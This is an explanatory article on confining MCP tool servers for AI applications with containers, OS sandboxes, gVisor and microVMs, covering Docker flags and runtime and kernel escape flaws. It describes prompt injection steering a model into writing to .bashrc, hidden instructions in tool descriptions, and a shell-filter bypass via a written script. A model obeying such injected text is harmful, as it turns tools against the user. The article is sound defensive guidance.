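# Running AI tool servers in isolated runtimes: containers, virtual machines, immutable deployment and configuration drift

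## What an AI tool server is and what it can reach by default

An AI tool server is a program that offers an AI application functions it can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. A language model on its own produces only text, and tool servers turn some of that text into actions. Most AI applications connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 developers were downloading MCP's Python and JavaScript packages more than eight million times a week.

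Many tool servers run on the user's computer with all the user's rights, so a bad one can do nearly anything the user can. Isolated runtimes, such as containers and virtual machines, are meant to reduce a server's reach, which is everything its process can read, change, run or contact, including what its credentials allow elsewhere. A container is a process, or a group of processes, with a restricted view of the machine. It still shares the machine's operating system kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and devices. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. Both start from an image, the packaged set of files that the program inside needs.

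### Host, client and server

The host application is the program the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains one or more MCP clients, each of which connects to one tool server. The server publishes a list of its tools, with a name, a description and a set of parameters for each.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines two standard ways for a client to connect to a server. Under stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output, one message per line. Under Streamable HTTP, the server runs as a web service and the client sends each message as an HTTP request to a single address. Local servers came first, and remote ones spread later because several applications can share one and nobody has to update copies on individual machines,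 according to *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) by the software security company JFrog. The messages are the same either way, and since the July 2026 revision every request is self-contained, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a developer has installed a server to read the files in one project folder and call one web service, an issue tracker, with one access token. The server offers two tools, `read_file` and `post_ticket`, and the developer asks the AI application to open a ticket about a failing test. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general sequence of a call, which for this server goes as follows.

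1. The host application sends the developer's request to the model, together with the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model produces a structured request that names `read_file` and gives the path of the test log.
3. The client wraps this in an MCP message and writes it to the server's input. Many hosts ask the user to approve the call first.
4. The server process opens the log with an ordinary system call. The operating system checks whether the user's account may read that file, and supplies the contents.
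5. The server writes the contents to its output, and the client returns them to the model.
6. The model requests `post_ticket`. The server sends the text and the token to the issue tracker, which accepts the token and creates the ticket.

The model never accesses the file or the tracker directly. In step 4 the operating system checks the account's rights, and in step 6 the tracker checks the token, but neither check depends on what the developer asked for. The approval dialog in step 3 doesn't help much either, because it shows the arguments of the call, while the code that runs afterwards can open other files as well.

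### What a local server inherits

To install a local server, the user typically adds a few lines to the host's configuration file. JFrog's sample consists of the command `npx`, the package name `mcp-remote` and a web address. npx launches packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and uvx does the same for Python. According to *What is a Local MCP Server?*, a glossary entry from the vendor PolicyLayer, the launcher fetches the package and runs it immediately, so most local servers have no permanent installation.

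What runs is an ordinary process under the user's account. A subprocess gets the rights of the account that started it, and nothing in an npx command takes any of them away. For the example server, the gap between the job and the default reach looks like this:

| | What the job needs | What the process can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one project folder | Read, change or delete nearly all of the user's files: other projects, SSH keys, browser data, the host's own configuration |
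| Environment variables | The one that holds the token | Every variable the host passes on |
| Credentials | One token, for posting tickets | That token with all the permissions it carries, plus any cloud, Git or registry login stored in a readable file |
| Network | One web service | Any internet address, the local network, and services on the same machine such as a test database |
| Programs | None | Any program the user can start, including a shell |
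| Later sessions | Nothing | Startup files such as `.bashrc`, which run code after the server itself has stopped |

Hosts differ in how much of their environment they pass to a server, and some pass only a few basic variables plus those named in the configuration file. This filter offers limited protection on Linux, where a process can usually read the environment of the same user's other processes. macOS asks for consent before an application opens certain protected data, but users grant it. Hasan and colleagues found a server for Apple's Notes application that requires full disk access. Without an administrator's password, a server cannot read other users' files or replace system software. That limit gives little protection on a developer's laptop, because the source code, keys and logins are all in the developer's own account.

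A remote server has none of this access. It runs on its operator's machine and receives only what the client sends. It still needs credentials because it usually has to call another system. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes two arrangements. In one, the operator puts the key on the server, either in the code or at startup, and often every user gets the same permissions. In the other, the client supplies a token, which Trend Micro considers the safest method if developers implement it correctly. If the example server moved to a remote host under the first arrangement, it could no longer reach the laptop's files, but the issue tracker would be as exposed as before. A shared remote server may also hold tokens for many people.

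### What the protocol enforces

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of messages between applications and servers. Its documentation limits the standard's scope to the exchange of context and describes no mechanism for confining a server process. If the example server declares a tool that reads one folder, that declaration only describes an interface, so the process can still open any other file without violating the message format.

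The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy notes that a client and server connected over stdio may run with equivalent privilege. The official software kits defend neither against the other, so the policy does not count attacks between them as vulnerabilities in MCP. Over HTTP, MCP offers optional authorization based on OAuth, the common standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to a service. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that many deployments implement this authorization only in part. The paper also notes that MCP leaves input validation, capability restriction and the separation of one tool from another to the individual server.

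Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact, untruncated command and get their approval. It also prohibits servers from accepting tokens meant for someone else, but it only recommends sandboxing. The requirements work only if developers follow them, and approval does not change the rights a command runs with.

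### Malicious, compromised, vulnerable and misdirected servers

Four different things can turn this reach against the user, and they call for different defences.

A malicious server is written to do harm. MCP Directory's *MCP Security 2026* cites a real case from September 2025, a server package called postmark-mcp that contained a backdoor. An attacker may not even need to write a server. Model Context Protocol's guidance includes an example of a startup command that launches a package and, in the same line, uploads the user's private SSH key.

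A compromised server started as legitimate software, but an attacker later took over the maintainer's account, or a library the server depends on, and shipped altered code. The effect on the user is the same as if the server had been malicious from the start, but a review before installation would have found nothing wrong because the code had not yet been altered.

A vulnerable server has an honest author but contains a flaw that outsiders can exploit. The standard example is mcp-remote, which had the flaw listed as CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalogue of security defects. mcp-remote lets host applications that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The host launches it like any local server, and it relays messages to the remote server. JFrog, whose researchers found the flaw, rated its severity 9.6 out of 10.

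The attack begins when mcp-remote contacts a hostile remote server. The server replies that the user must log in, and mcp-remote fetches a document that contains the address of the login page. Affected versions passed this address unchecked to a helper library that opens web browsers. On Windows, the library builds a command containing the address for PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, and PowerShell evaluates anything between `$(` and `)` as a further command. The address parser encoded spaces, which broke any command with arguments. The researchers avoided this by inventing an address scheme in which the parser did not encode spaces, and then ran a command of their choice that wrote a file to the victim's disk.

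On macOS and Linux, attackers could start programs but had little control over the arguments. An attacker on the same local network could also target users of a legitimate server by intercepting an unencrypted connection to it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote have the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. MITRE's catalogue entry, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), recorded no exploitation on the day of disclosure. The flaw shows that using a remote server can still put a laptop at risk, because mcp-remote runs locally with the user's full rights.

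In the remaining case, the server has no bug and works as intended, but an attacker misuses it through prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a ticket, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Hasan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks a model into adding lines to `.bashrc` through a tool with permission to write files. Those lines then open a port for the attacker.

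An attacker who controls a malicious or compromised server, or exploits a flaw as serious as the one in mcp-remote, can run code inside the server process and reach everything in the right-hand column of the table. An attacker who relies on misdirection can use only the tools the server offers. In the example server, these are `read_file` and `post_ticket`, which are still enough to copy the project's source code into a ticket that outsiders can read.

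With more powerful tools, the difference disappears. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm` (delete). An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script. The filter inspects only the text of the command that runs the script, so it misses the forbidden command inside. Checks in a server's own code are worth having, but this attack is a good reason not to treat them as a limit on what the server can reach.

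### How much access servers use, and how many have flaws

Li and colleagues made the most direct measurement of which sensitive functions tool servers use. They downloaded the source code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market, a directory site, and searched it automatically for calls to these functions, without running the code. Network functions appeared in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File functions appeared in 613 (24%), and low-level memory functions in 25.

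These figures count capabilities, most of which are surely legitimate, since a server for a web service has to use the network. The figures are also probably too low, because the scan skipped third-party libraries. They still support setting limits for each server individually. If about three quarters of servers contain no file functions of their own, a default that opens the whole home directory to every server is far too broad.

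The paper further concludes that less popular servers are the more aggressive ones, since those with ten or fewer stars on the code-sharing site GitHub account for 1,837 sensitive calls, far more than any other group. This looks like a mistake. The totals by star count add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, and the network column adds up to exactly 1,438, the number of servers with network functions. The table evidently counts servers, and the unpopular group is large because most servers are unpopular. Dividing by the size of each group gives a different result:

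| GitHub stars | Servers | Use network functions | Use system functions | Use file functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Popular servers are more likely to start programs and handle files, probably in part because their repositories are larger. A high star count doesn't justify running a server without limits.

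Hasan and colleagues scanned 583 servers for flaws with SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker. The figure often cited for their study, 1,899, is the number of servers they collected in March 2025 (343 from Anthropic's own list and 1,556 from a search of GitHub) before dropping every repository with fewer than ten stars. SonarQube found at least one vulnerability in 42 of the scanned servers, or 7.2%. The most common kind, found in 3.6% of them, was a credential in the published code, including working-format keys for OpenAI and Google services.

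The other headline figure, that 5.5% of servers show signs of tool poisoning (hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description), has much weaker support. The specialised scanner processed only 73 of the 83 randomly sampled servers and flagged four, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The scanner reads only tool descriptions, and it missed problems that the researchers noticed by hand, including the Notes server's requirement for full-disk access.

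Later counts are larger. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) gathered 67,057 servers from public registries in the summer of 2025.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found only 8,060 valid servers across six directory sites, whose listings were inflated by low-value entries, so estimates of the field's size depend a good deal on what one counts. Neither figure updates the breakdown of servers by file, network and system access.

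The scans of 2026 mostly look for flaws, and their results are hard to reconcile. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that the security company Island flagged concerns in 49% of 33,563 server builds, though it did not present these as confirmed vulnerabilities. Zha and colleagues obtained 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers, checked 150 of them by hand in a sandbox and confirmed 124. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined over 19,000 repositories and judged only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that their AI tools identified to be exploitable. The two confirmation rates, 83% and 4%, differ widely and rest on different tools and criteria, so a raw total of findings is a poor measure of how many servers an attacker could break into.

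Remote servers have had less scrutiny. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) detected over 21,000 server instances on the public internet and tested some of them while they were running. Of these, 91.8% had no OAuth authentication. Some may be open on purpose, as a public documentation search would be. That explanation is less plausible for the 687 tool instances that offered shell commands without access controls.

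## How containers and operating system sandboxes confine a tool server

To put the example server in a container, the developer edits one entry in the host application's configuration file so that it runs `docker run` instead of `npx`. Docker, the best-known container software, starts the server from an image and connects its input and output to the host application, so the MCP messages stay the same. The Linux kernel confines the server using several features, each of which restricts a different kind of access. Docker turns some of these on by default and others only on request.

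Docker Desktop, the version for macOS and Windows, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share that machine's kernel, so a server that escapes its container first reaches the virtual machine, not the host.

### What each Linux mechanism removes

Containers confine a tool server mainly through namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that all processes on a machine normally share, such as the file tree or the list of running programs. The example server can access only the files in its image and any host folders the developer mounts (makes visible inside the container). The SSH keys, the browser data and `.bashrc` have no path inside the container. The server also can't access the user's other processes, so it can't read their environment variables.

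The network namespace gives the container its own network interfaces, so `localhost` no longer leads to the developer's test database. But the container can still contact other containers on the same host, and by default it can contact the internet too. Docker's security documentation compares containers on one host to physical machines connected to a common Ethernet switch.

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They can stop a faulty server from freezing the laptop, but they don't restrict its access to data.

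Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about forty capabilities. Red Hat lists the 14 that Docker leaves to a container's root process, which include the rights to ignore file permissions and create device files. Once Docker has dropped a capability, no process in the container can get it back, even by running a setuid program (one that runs with its owner's rights, usually root's).

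The example server had no root powers under npx, but in a default container it runs as root unless the image names another user. Root inside the container has the same user ID as root on the host. The namespaces keep this mostly harmless, but a server that breaks out of such a container on Linux may end up with more power than it had under npx.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to do something, such as open a file. Docker's default profile lists the permitted calls, and any other call fails with a permission error. The profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker's seccomp documentation describes it as only "moderately protective". Many of the blocked calls, such as those that load kernel modules, would fail anyway because the container lacks the required capability. But the filter also closes gaps by blocking access to the kernel's key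 store, which has no namespace of its own, and to io_uring, a fast input and output interface whose flaws have allowed breakouts. In a Datadog Security Labs demonstration, `unshare`, a command that creates new namespaces, fails in a standard container and succeeds once the filter is off. The filter reduces the amount of kernel code that the example server can attack, but it does not limit which files or network addresses the server can reach.

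AppArmor and SELinux provide mandatory access control, which means the machine's administrator sets rules that a file's owner can't override. Debian and Ubuntu use AppArmor, while Fedora and Red Hat's systems use SELinux. For the example server, these rules mostly serve as a backup to protect sensitive kernel files if another mechanism fails.

User namespaces give a container its own set of user IDs, so root inside the container maps to an unprivileged user outside it who owns none of the developer's files. The advisory *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2* from runc, the program that creates most containers, "strongly" recommends them to all users. Docker has supported them since version 1.10 but leaves them off by default. Virtua Cloud's *Docker Security Hardening* warns that mounted files owned by the host's root account appear inside the container to belong to nobody.

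Rootless mode also runs the Docker daemon, the background service that creates containers, under an ordinary account. If the example server escaped from rootless Docker, it would have the developer's rights, the same rights it has when npx runs it directly. If it escaped from a standard daemon with user namespaces, it would have only the rights of an account that owns almost nothing. The standard daemon with user namespaces is therefore better at limiting an escape on a single-user laptop, but with rootless mode a flaw in the daemon doesn't directly give an attacker root access.

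A read-only root filesystem stops the server from changing the files that came with its image, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server can't replace its code or leave a script there for later. The setting doesn't affect mounted folders, which need their own read-only option.

### What Docker turns on by default

| Protection | Default in Docker | How to request it or tighten it |
|---|---|---|
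| Namespaces for files, processes and network | On | |
| Control groups | On, with no limit on memory or processes | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` |
| Reduced capabilities | 14 remain | `--cap-drop=ALL` |
| Seccomp filter | On, if the kernel supports it | A custom profile |
| AppArmor profile | On, if the host uses AppArmor | A custom profile |
| SELinux rules | Off | `selinux-enabled` in the daemon's settings |
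| Ordinary user instead of root | Off, unless the image names a user | `--user` |
| Ban on gaining rights through setuid programs | Off | `--security-opt no-new-privileges` |
| User namespaces | Off | `userns-remap` in the daemon's settings |
| Rootless mode | Off | A separate setup |
| Read-only root filesystem | Off | `--read-only` |

The defaults are meant to work with software that was never written for confinement, so most protections that would break some existing images are off. The defaults also change between versions. According to Docker's release notes for version 29, containers have had a private time namespace by default since May 2026, on kernels that support it, and the default profiles have blocked obsolete types of network socket since November.

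Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, has its own setting for the system call filter. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* explains that a container gets the runtime's default filter only if its configuration specifies it or the machine's administrator has enabled it as the default. A tool server can therefore lose the filter when it moves from a laptop to a company cluster, even if nobody turned it off.

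### A start command for the example server

The following command assumes Docker Engine on Linux in its standard mode, with the daemon running as root.

```
docker run --rm -i \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/project,dst=/project,readonly \
  --env TRACKER_TOKEN \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --pids-limit 100 --memory 512m --cpus 1 \
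  --network tracker-only \
  example/ticket-server@sha256:<digest>
```

`-i` keeps the server's input open, which stdio needs, and `--rm` deletes the container when the server stops. The last line names the image by its digest, a hash of its exact contents. The table starts from a container with none of the other flags and adds them in order.

| After adding | What the server can still reach |
|---|---|
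| `docker run --rm -i` and the image | The image's files, any internet address, the local network, other containers, and unlimited memory and processor time, all as root with 14 capabilities. It has neither the project nor the token, so it can't do its job |
| `--mount … readonly` | Also the project folder, for reading, with any passwords someone has saved in it |
| `--env TRACKER_TOKEN` | Also the issue tracker, with every permission the token carries |
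| `--user 1000:1000` | The same files and network, but as an ordinary user with no active capabilities. A setuid program in the image could make it root again |
| `--cap-drop=ALL` | The same, except that even a process that became root would have no capabilities |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | The same, and setuid programs no longer raise its rights |
| `--read-only --tmpfs /tmp` | It can write only to `/tmp`, which is held in memory and vanishes with the container |
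| `--pids-limit`, `--memory`, `--cpus` | At most 100 processes and threads, 512 megabytes of memory and one processor's worth of time |
| `--network tracker-only` | On the network, only the issue tracker |

The ID 1000 usually belongs to the first personal account on a Linux machine, so `--user 1000:1000` lets the server read the developer's files in the mounted folder. If the server escaped the container, it would have the developer's rights, but not root's. `docker run` has no flag that limits a container to certain web addresses, so the developer has to create the `tracker-only` network first, with a proxy that enforces an outbound allowlist.

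With every flag in place, the server can read one folder, use one token at one service and write to a temporary directory, which is close to what the job needs. It can still leak the project's source code by putting it in a ticket. It can also make most system calls, which go to the same kernel that runs everything else on the machine.

### Sandboxes that need no image

Operating systems can also confine a program that is already installed, without an image or a daemon. On Linux, bubblewrap uses the same kernel namespaces as Docker but builds the program's view of the file system from folders on the host. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process restrict its own rights. The process gives the kernel a list of folders it will need, and the kernel then denies it and its child processes any other access that the rules cover. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a process's actions against a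 profile of rules on files, network connections and system services. AppContainer on Windows runs a process under a separate, low-privilege identity, so it can open only files whose permissions allow that identity.

| | Files | Network | Memory and processor limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The image and mounted folders | Own interfaces, with outbound traffic open by default | Available |
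| bubblewrap | Host folders that the caller adds | Shared with the host or cut off entirely | None |
| Landlock | Rules for each folder | On newer kernels, rules for TCP port numbers but not for addresses | None |
| Seatbelt | Rules for each path | Rules in the profile, too coarse for a list of websites | None |
| AppContainer | Files that admit its identity | Off until granted | None of its own |

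Most of these tools can't restrict a server to one website by themselves. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime adds this ability. Anthropic built it for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce permission prompts, and says it can also be used for other processes, including MCP servers. To use it, a developer puts the runtime's command, `srt`, before the server's usual start command and lists the folders and network hosts the server may use.

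On macOS the runtime generates a Seatbelt profile, and on Linux it starts bubblewrap with a separate network namespace and also uses seccomp. On both systems, permitted traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against the list, according to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*. Windows support is more recent, and Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* still describes it as an alpha version.

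A container starts with none of the host's files and the developer adds one folder, whereas sandboxes for desktop tools often start with access to all the files and block some. According to Claude Code's documentation, its sandboxed shell can by default write to the current working directory and read the entire computer, except for certain denied directories. Under rules like these, the example server could not modify `.bashrc` or the other projects, but it could read the SSH keys. The network list would limit where it could send them, but that list has to include the issue tracker, so the server could send them there. A developer who uses this kind of sandbox for a tool server should therefore block reading of the home directory and then allow the project folder, which both bubblewrap and Seatbelt can be configured to do.

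An operating system sandbox is convenient because there is no image to build and the server uses the machine's existing copy of Node.js or Python. However, the sandbox depends on the code that translates a short settings file into kernel rules. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug in which the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains, which is the policy a developer would write to block all network access. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

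Anthropic uses different kinds of boundary for different products. According to its overview, quoted by Willison (2026), Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap on the user's own machine, while Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, runs in a full virtual machine.

### Privileged mode and the Docker socket

Two common settings undo nearly everything in the start command.

The first is `--privileged`. It gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and it turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles. The namespaces remain, but a root process that can use the host's disk directly and mount filesystems can reach the developer's home folder without being given a path to it. For the example server, this flag would expose the SSH keys and the other projects again, this time to a process with root's rights. The narrower option `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN` adds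 only one capability, but it covers so many administrative operations, including mounting, that it restores a good part of the access `--privileged` gives.

The second is the Docker socket, the file `/var/run/docker.sock`, through which programs send commands to the daemon. A tool server that manages containers needs some way to send these commands, and the easiest is to mount the socket into the server's container. But anyone who can send commands to the daemon can have it start a new container with the host's whole filesystem mounted and writable. Docker's security documentation therefore reserves control of the daemon for trusted users. The flags on the server's own container offer no protection, because the server can request a second container without them. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help either, because programs can still send commands through it.

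Docker sells a feature called Enhanced Container Isolation that can restrict which commands a container sends through a mounted socket. In September 2025, Docker announced that Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for these restrictions (CVE-2025-10657), so users of that version who had configured them did not have this protection until version 4.47.0.

A more serious flaw in Docker Desktop gave every container the equivalent of a mounted socket. The daemon also listened on an internal network address, and until version 4.44.3 in August 2025 any container could send it commands there without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025) notes that on Windows those commands could mount the host's drive with the rights of the user running Docker Desktop. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Security Affairs' *Docker fixes critical Desktop flaw allowing container escapes* quotes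 a description of the flaw as "a simple oversight" and names Felix Boulet and Philippe Dugre as its discoverers.

Enhanced Container Isolation did not stop this attack. Most of the flags in the example's start command would not have stopped it either, because the attack needed only an ordinary web request, which an unprivileged process with no capabilities can send. Allowing network connections only to the issue tracker probably would have stopped it.

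### Flaws in the container runtime

Creating a container takes administrative rights, and the program that does it has to work with files that the image's author chose. That program is usually runC, which the container managers Docker, Podman and containerd all use. On November 5, 2025, runC's maintainers disclosed three flaws that each allowed a full escape to the host. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three bypassed the same restriction on writing to the `/proc` files that expose kernel settings, some of which affect the whole machine.

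- In CVE-2025-31133, runC covered sensitive files with a harmless substitute from inside the container, but didn't make sure that the substitute was what it should have been.
- CVE-2025-52565 was much the same mistake in a different place, the setup of the container's console.
- In CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect writes that runC itself made. Among these was the step that puts a container under its AppArmor or SELinux rules, so the container could start without them.

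The maintainers fixed the flaws with more than 20 patches, in runC 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, and Docker shipped the fixes in Engine 28.5.2 on the day of disclosure. An attack required a container with specially prepared mount settings, which in practice meant running an untrusted image. The CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts many container projects, notes that a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can contain such settings too. The flaws therefore posed little risk to someone running a few reviewed servers, but a much greater risk to anyone who installs unknown tool servers and relies on the container to make that safe.

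How much the optional protections would have helped differs from flaw to flaw:

| | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Helped | Helped | Not listed as a mitigation |
| Ordinary user, no setuid | Helped | Helped | Not listed as a mitigation |
| Rootless mode | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Blocked most of it |
| Default AppArmor profile | Helped | No help | No help against the full attack |
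| SELinux | No help | Helped | No help against the full attack |

Even the "helped" entries in the last two rows are weak, because an attacker could use the third flaw to remove the AppArmor or SELinux rules and then exploit one of the others. The `--user` line of the start command is more reliable, because the kernel protects these settings with ordinary file permissions that allow only root to write to them. Dropping capabilities while still running the server as root would probably not have been enough, since root would still own the files.

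Sarai also contacted the developers of other runtimes, two of which, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. LXC has similar bugs, but its policy treats any container without a user namespace as insecure, so it doesn't count escapes from such containers as security issues.

In the flaws of 2026, privileged software again trusts something inside the container. In June the runC maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-41579, which let a malicious image delete or create certain files on the host. They explained that Docker users were safe because Docker places a read-only layer over the part of the image that the attack relies on, but that Podman and containerd users were exposed (Openwall, 2026). The effect was small, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates the severity at 3.3 out of 10. Still, the risk from the same image and the same version of runC depended on whether the machine used Docker,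 Podman or containerd.

Several other cases involve `docker cp`, the command that copies files between a container and the host. Until Engine 29.5.1, released in May 2026, this command could run a decompression program from the container's own files with the host's root rights. The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-135124, is directly relevant to the example server. While someone copied files into a running container, a process inside it could make a read-only mounted folder writable, and the copied files could then alter the folder on the host. Docker fixed this in version 29.10.1 on November 24, 2026. The simplest defence is to avoid using `docker cp` on a hostile container, since the attack depends on the developer doing so.

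Building a stranger's tool server image from source is risky because the build runs the stranger's code before the restrictions in the container's start command apply. Docker's June 2026 release fixed a flaw that let a malicious build component switch off seccomp and AppArmor for the container that runs the build steps.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

Even with correct flags and a perfect runtime, a confined server could still exploit a kernel flaw that it can reach through a permitted system call. Containers share a kernel with other programs, either the host's under Docker Engine on Linux or the virtual machine's under Docker Desktop. Sandboxes such as bubblewrap and Seatbelt rely on the kernel of the system they run on.

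Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a clear recent example of a kernel flaw that allows container escape. Researchers at the security company Theori disclosed it on April 29, 2026, but it had been in Linux since 2017. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits its discovery to a Theori researcher using AI-assisted analysis. The flaw let an ordinary user change a few bytes at a time in the page cache, the memory where the kernel keeps recently read files. The file on disk stayed the same, but every program that read it got the altered version. Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431* notes that attackers were using the flaw and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days after disclosure.

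All containers on a machine share one page cache. Docker (2026) confirms that the flaw could be exploited from a default container with no special capability, and that the changes were visible to the host and to other containers using the same files. Almost no line of the example's start command would have stopped the attack. A server running as an ordinary user with no capabilities could still alter the in-memory copy of any file it could read. On a Linux host, those files include the ones in the project folder, even though it is mounted read-only.

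Fixing the flaw required a new kernel, but many Linux distributions had none ready when the attack code became public. In the meantime, Docker tried to block the kernel's cryptographic sockets, the interface that the attack needed. It first used seccomp, on May 1. An older Linux system call, `socketcall`, can also open these sockets, but it passes its arguments in a form that seccomp can't inspect, so Docker blocked the whole call. This cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Five days later, Docker moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux, which act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. That version broke nothing, but on machines that used neither system, or had SELinux support off, as it is by default, `socketcall` could still open the sockets until the kernel was patched.

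Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws of the same kind, appeared a week after Copy Fail. Someone outside the coordinated disclosure had published it early, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. On May 8, most distributions still had no official patch, according to a notice from the University of Cologne (2026). By May 13, the university had warned of a further variant, Fragnesia, that worked even on kernels protected against Dirty Frag.

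Docker's default filter blocks some attacks on kernel flaws. In June 2026 the Taiwanese news site iThome reported a CISA warning that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw made public four years earlier. To exploit it from an ordinary container, an attacker must first create new namespaces, which the filter prevents. If the container's owner had turned the filter off, or its cluster had never turned it on, only an updated kernel would have protected it.

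## Virtual machines, user-space kernels and WebAssembly as stronger boundaries

Some boundaries protect better than a container against flaws like Copy Fail, because they keep most of a server's system calls away from the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, handles those calls in an ordinary program. A microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, handles them in its own kernel. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls and has to use the functions its runtime provides instead.

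### Opening one file in a container, in gVisor and in a microVM

Suppose an attacker controls the example server, which now opens `/project/test.log`.

In an ordinary container, the call to open a file goes directly to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter lets it through, and the kernel finds the path in the container's view of the file system, checks the permissions and returns a handle to the file. The attacker needs one flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call, and Docker's default filter permits more than 250 calls.

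gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it and passes it to the Sentry, a user-space kernel, which is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, describe the next step. The Sentry asks a separate process called the Gofer for the file, and the Gofer opens it on the host. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, written largely in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors.

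To reach the host, the attacker first has to take over the Sentry, then exploit a kernel flaw using only the few system calls that the Sentry's seccomp filter permits. A flaw in the Gofer would be another way out of the sandbox.

In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel inside the virtual machine. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the host isn't involved. Otherwise the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual device. The virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the machine and imitates its devices, carries out the request. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud, is a monitor that imitates very few devices. Kata Containers runs an ordinary container inside a microVM and can use Firecracker, QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor as the monitor.

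Kata can give the guest its files in two ways. With a block device, the guest gets a virtual disk, and the host handles only reads and writes of numbered blocks. With virtio-fs, a host program called virtiofsd opens host files for the guest, so changes to a shared folder appear on both sides. Abudraham and colleagues note that Kata typically uses block devices with Firecracker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its AI agents, and reports that the system's Firecracker machines don't support virtio-fs. The example server needs the developer's current project folder. With Firecracker, the developer would have to copy that folder onto a virtual disk, and later edits to the original would not appear in the copy.

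An attacker in a microVM normally has to take over the guest kernel first, because ordinary programs in the guest can't send arbitrary requests to the virtual devices. The attacker can then target the monitor, virtiofsd, or KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker comes with a tool that confines the monitor, so an attacker who takes over the monitor still has to get past the host's kernel. A flaw in KVM would give the attacker direct access to that kernel.

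| Runtime | What handles the request to open the file | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, through more than 250 permitted calls |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the Gofer | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a small set of calls; or the Gofer |
| MicroVM with a block device | The guest kernel, then the monitor | The guest kernel, then the monitor and its confinement; or the guest kernel, then KVM |
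| MicroVM with virtio-fs | The guest kernel, then virtiofsd | As above, with virtiofsd as a further target |

The Copy Fail attack would not work inside gVisor because it needs the kernel's cryptographic sockets, which the Sentry doesn't provide. In a microVM, it would work on an unpatched guest kernel, but it would alter the guest's file cache, not the host's.

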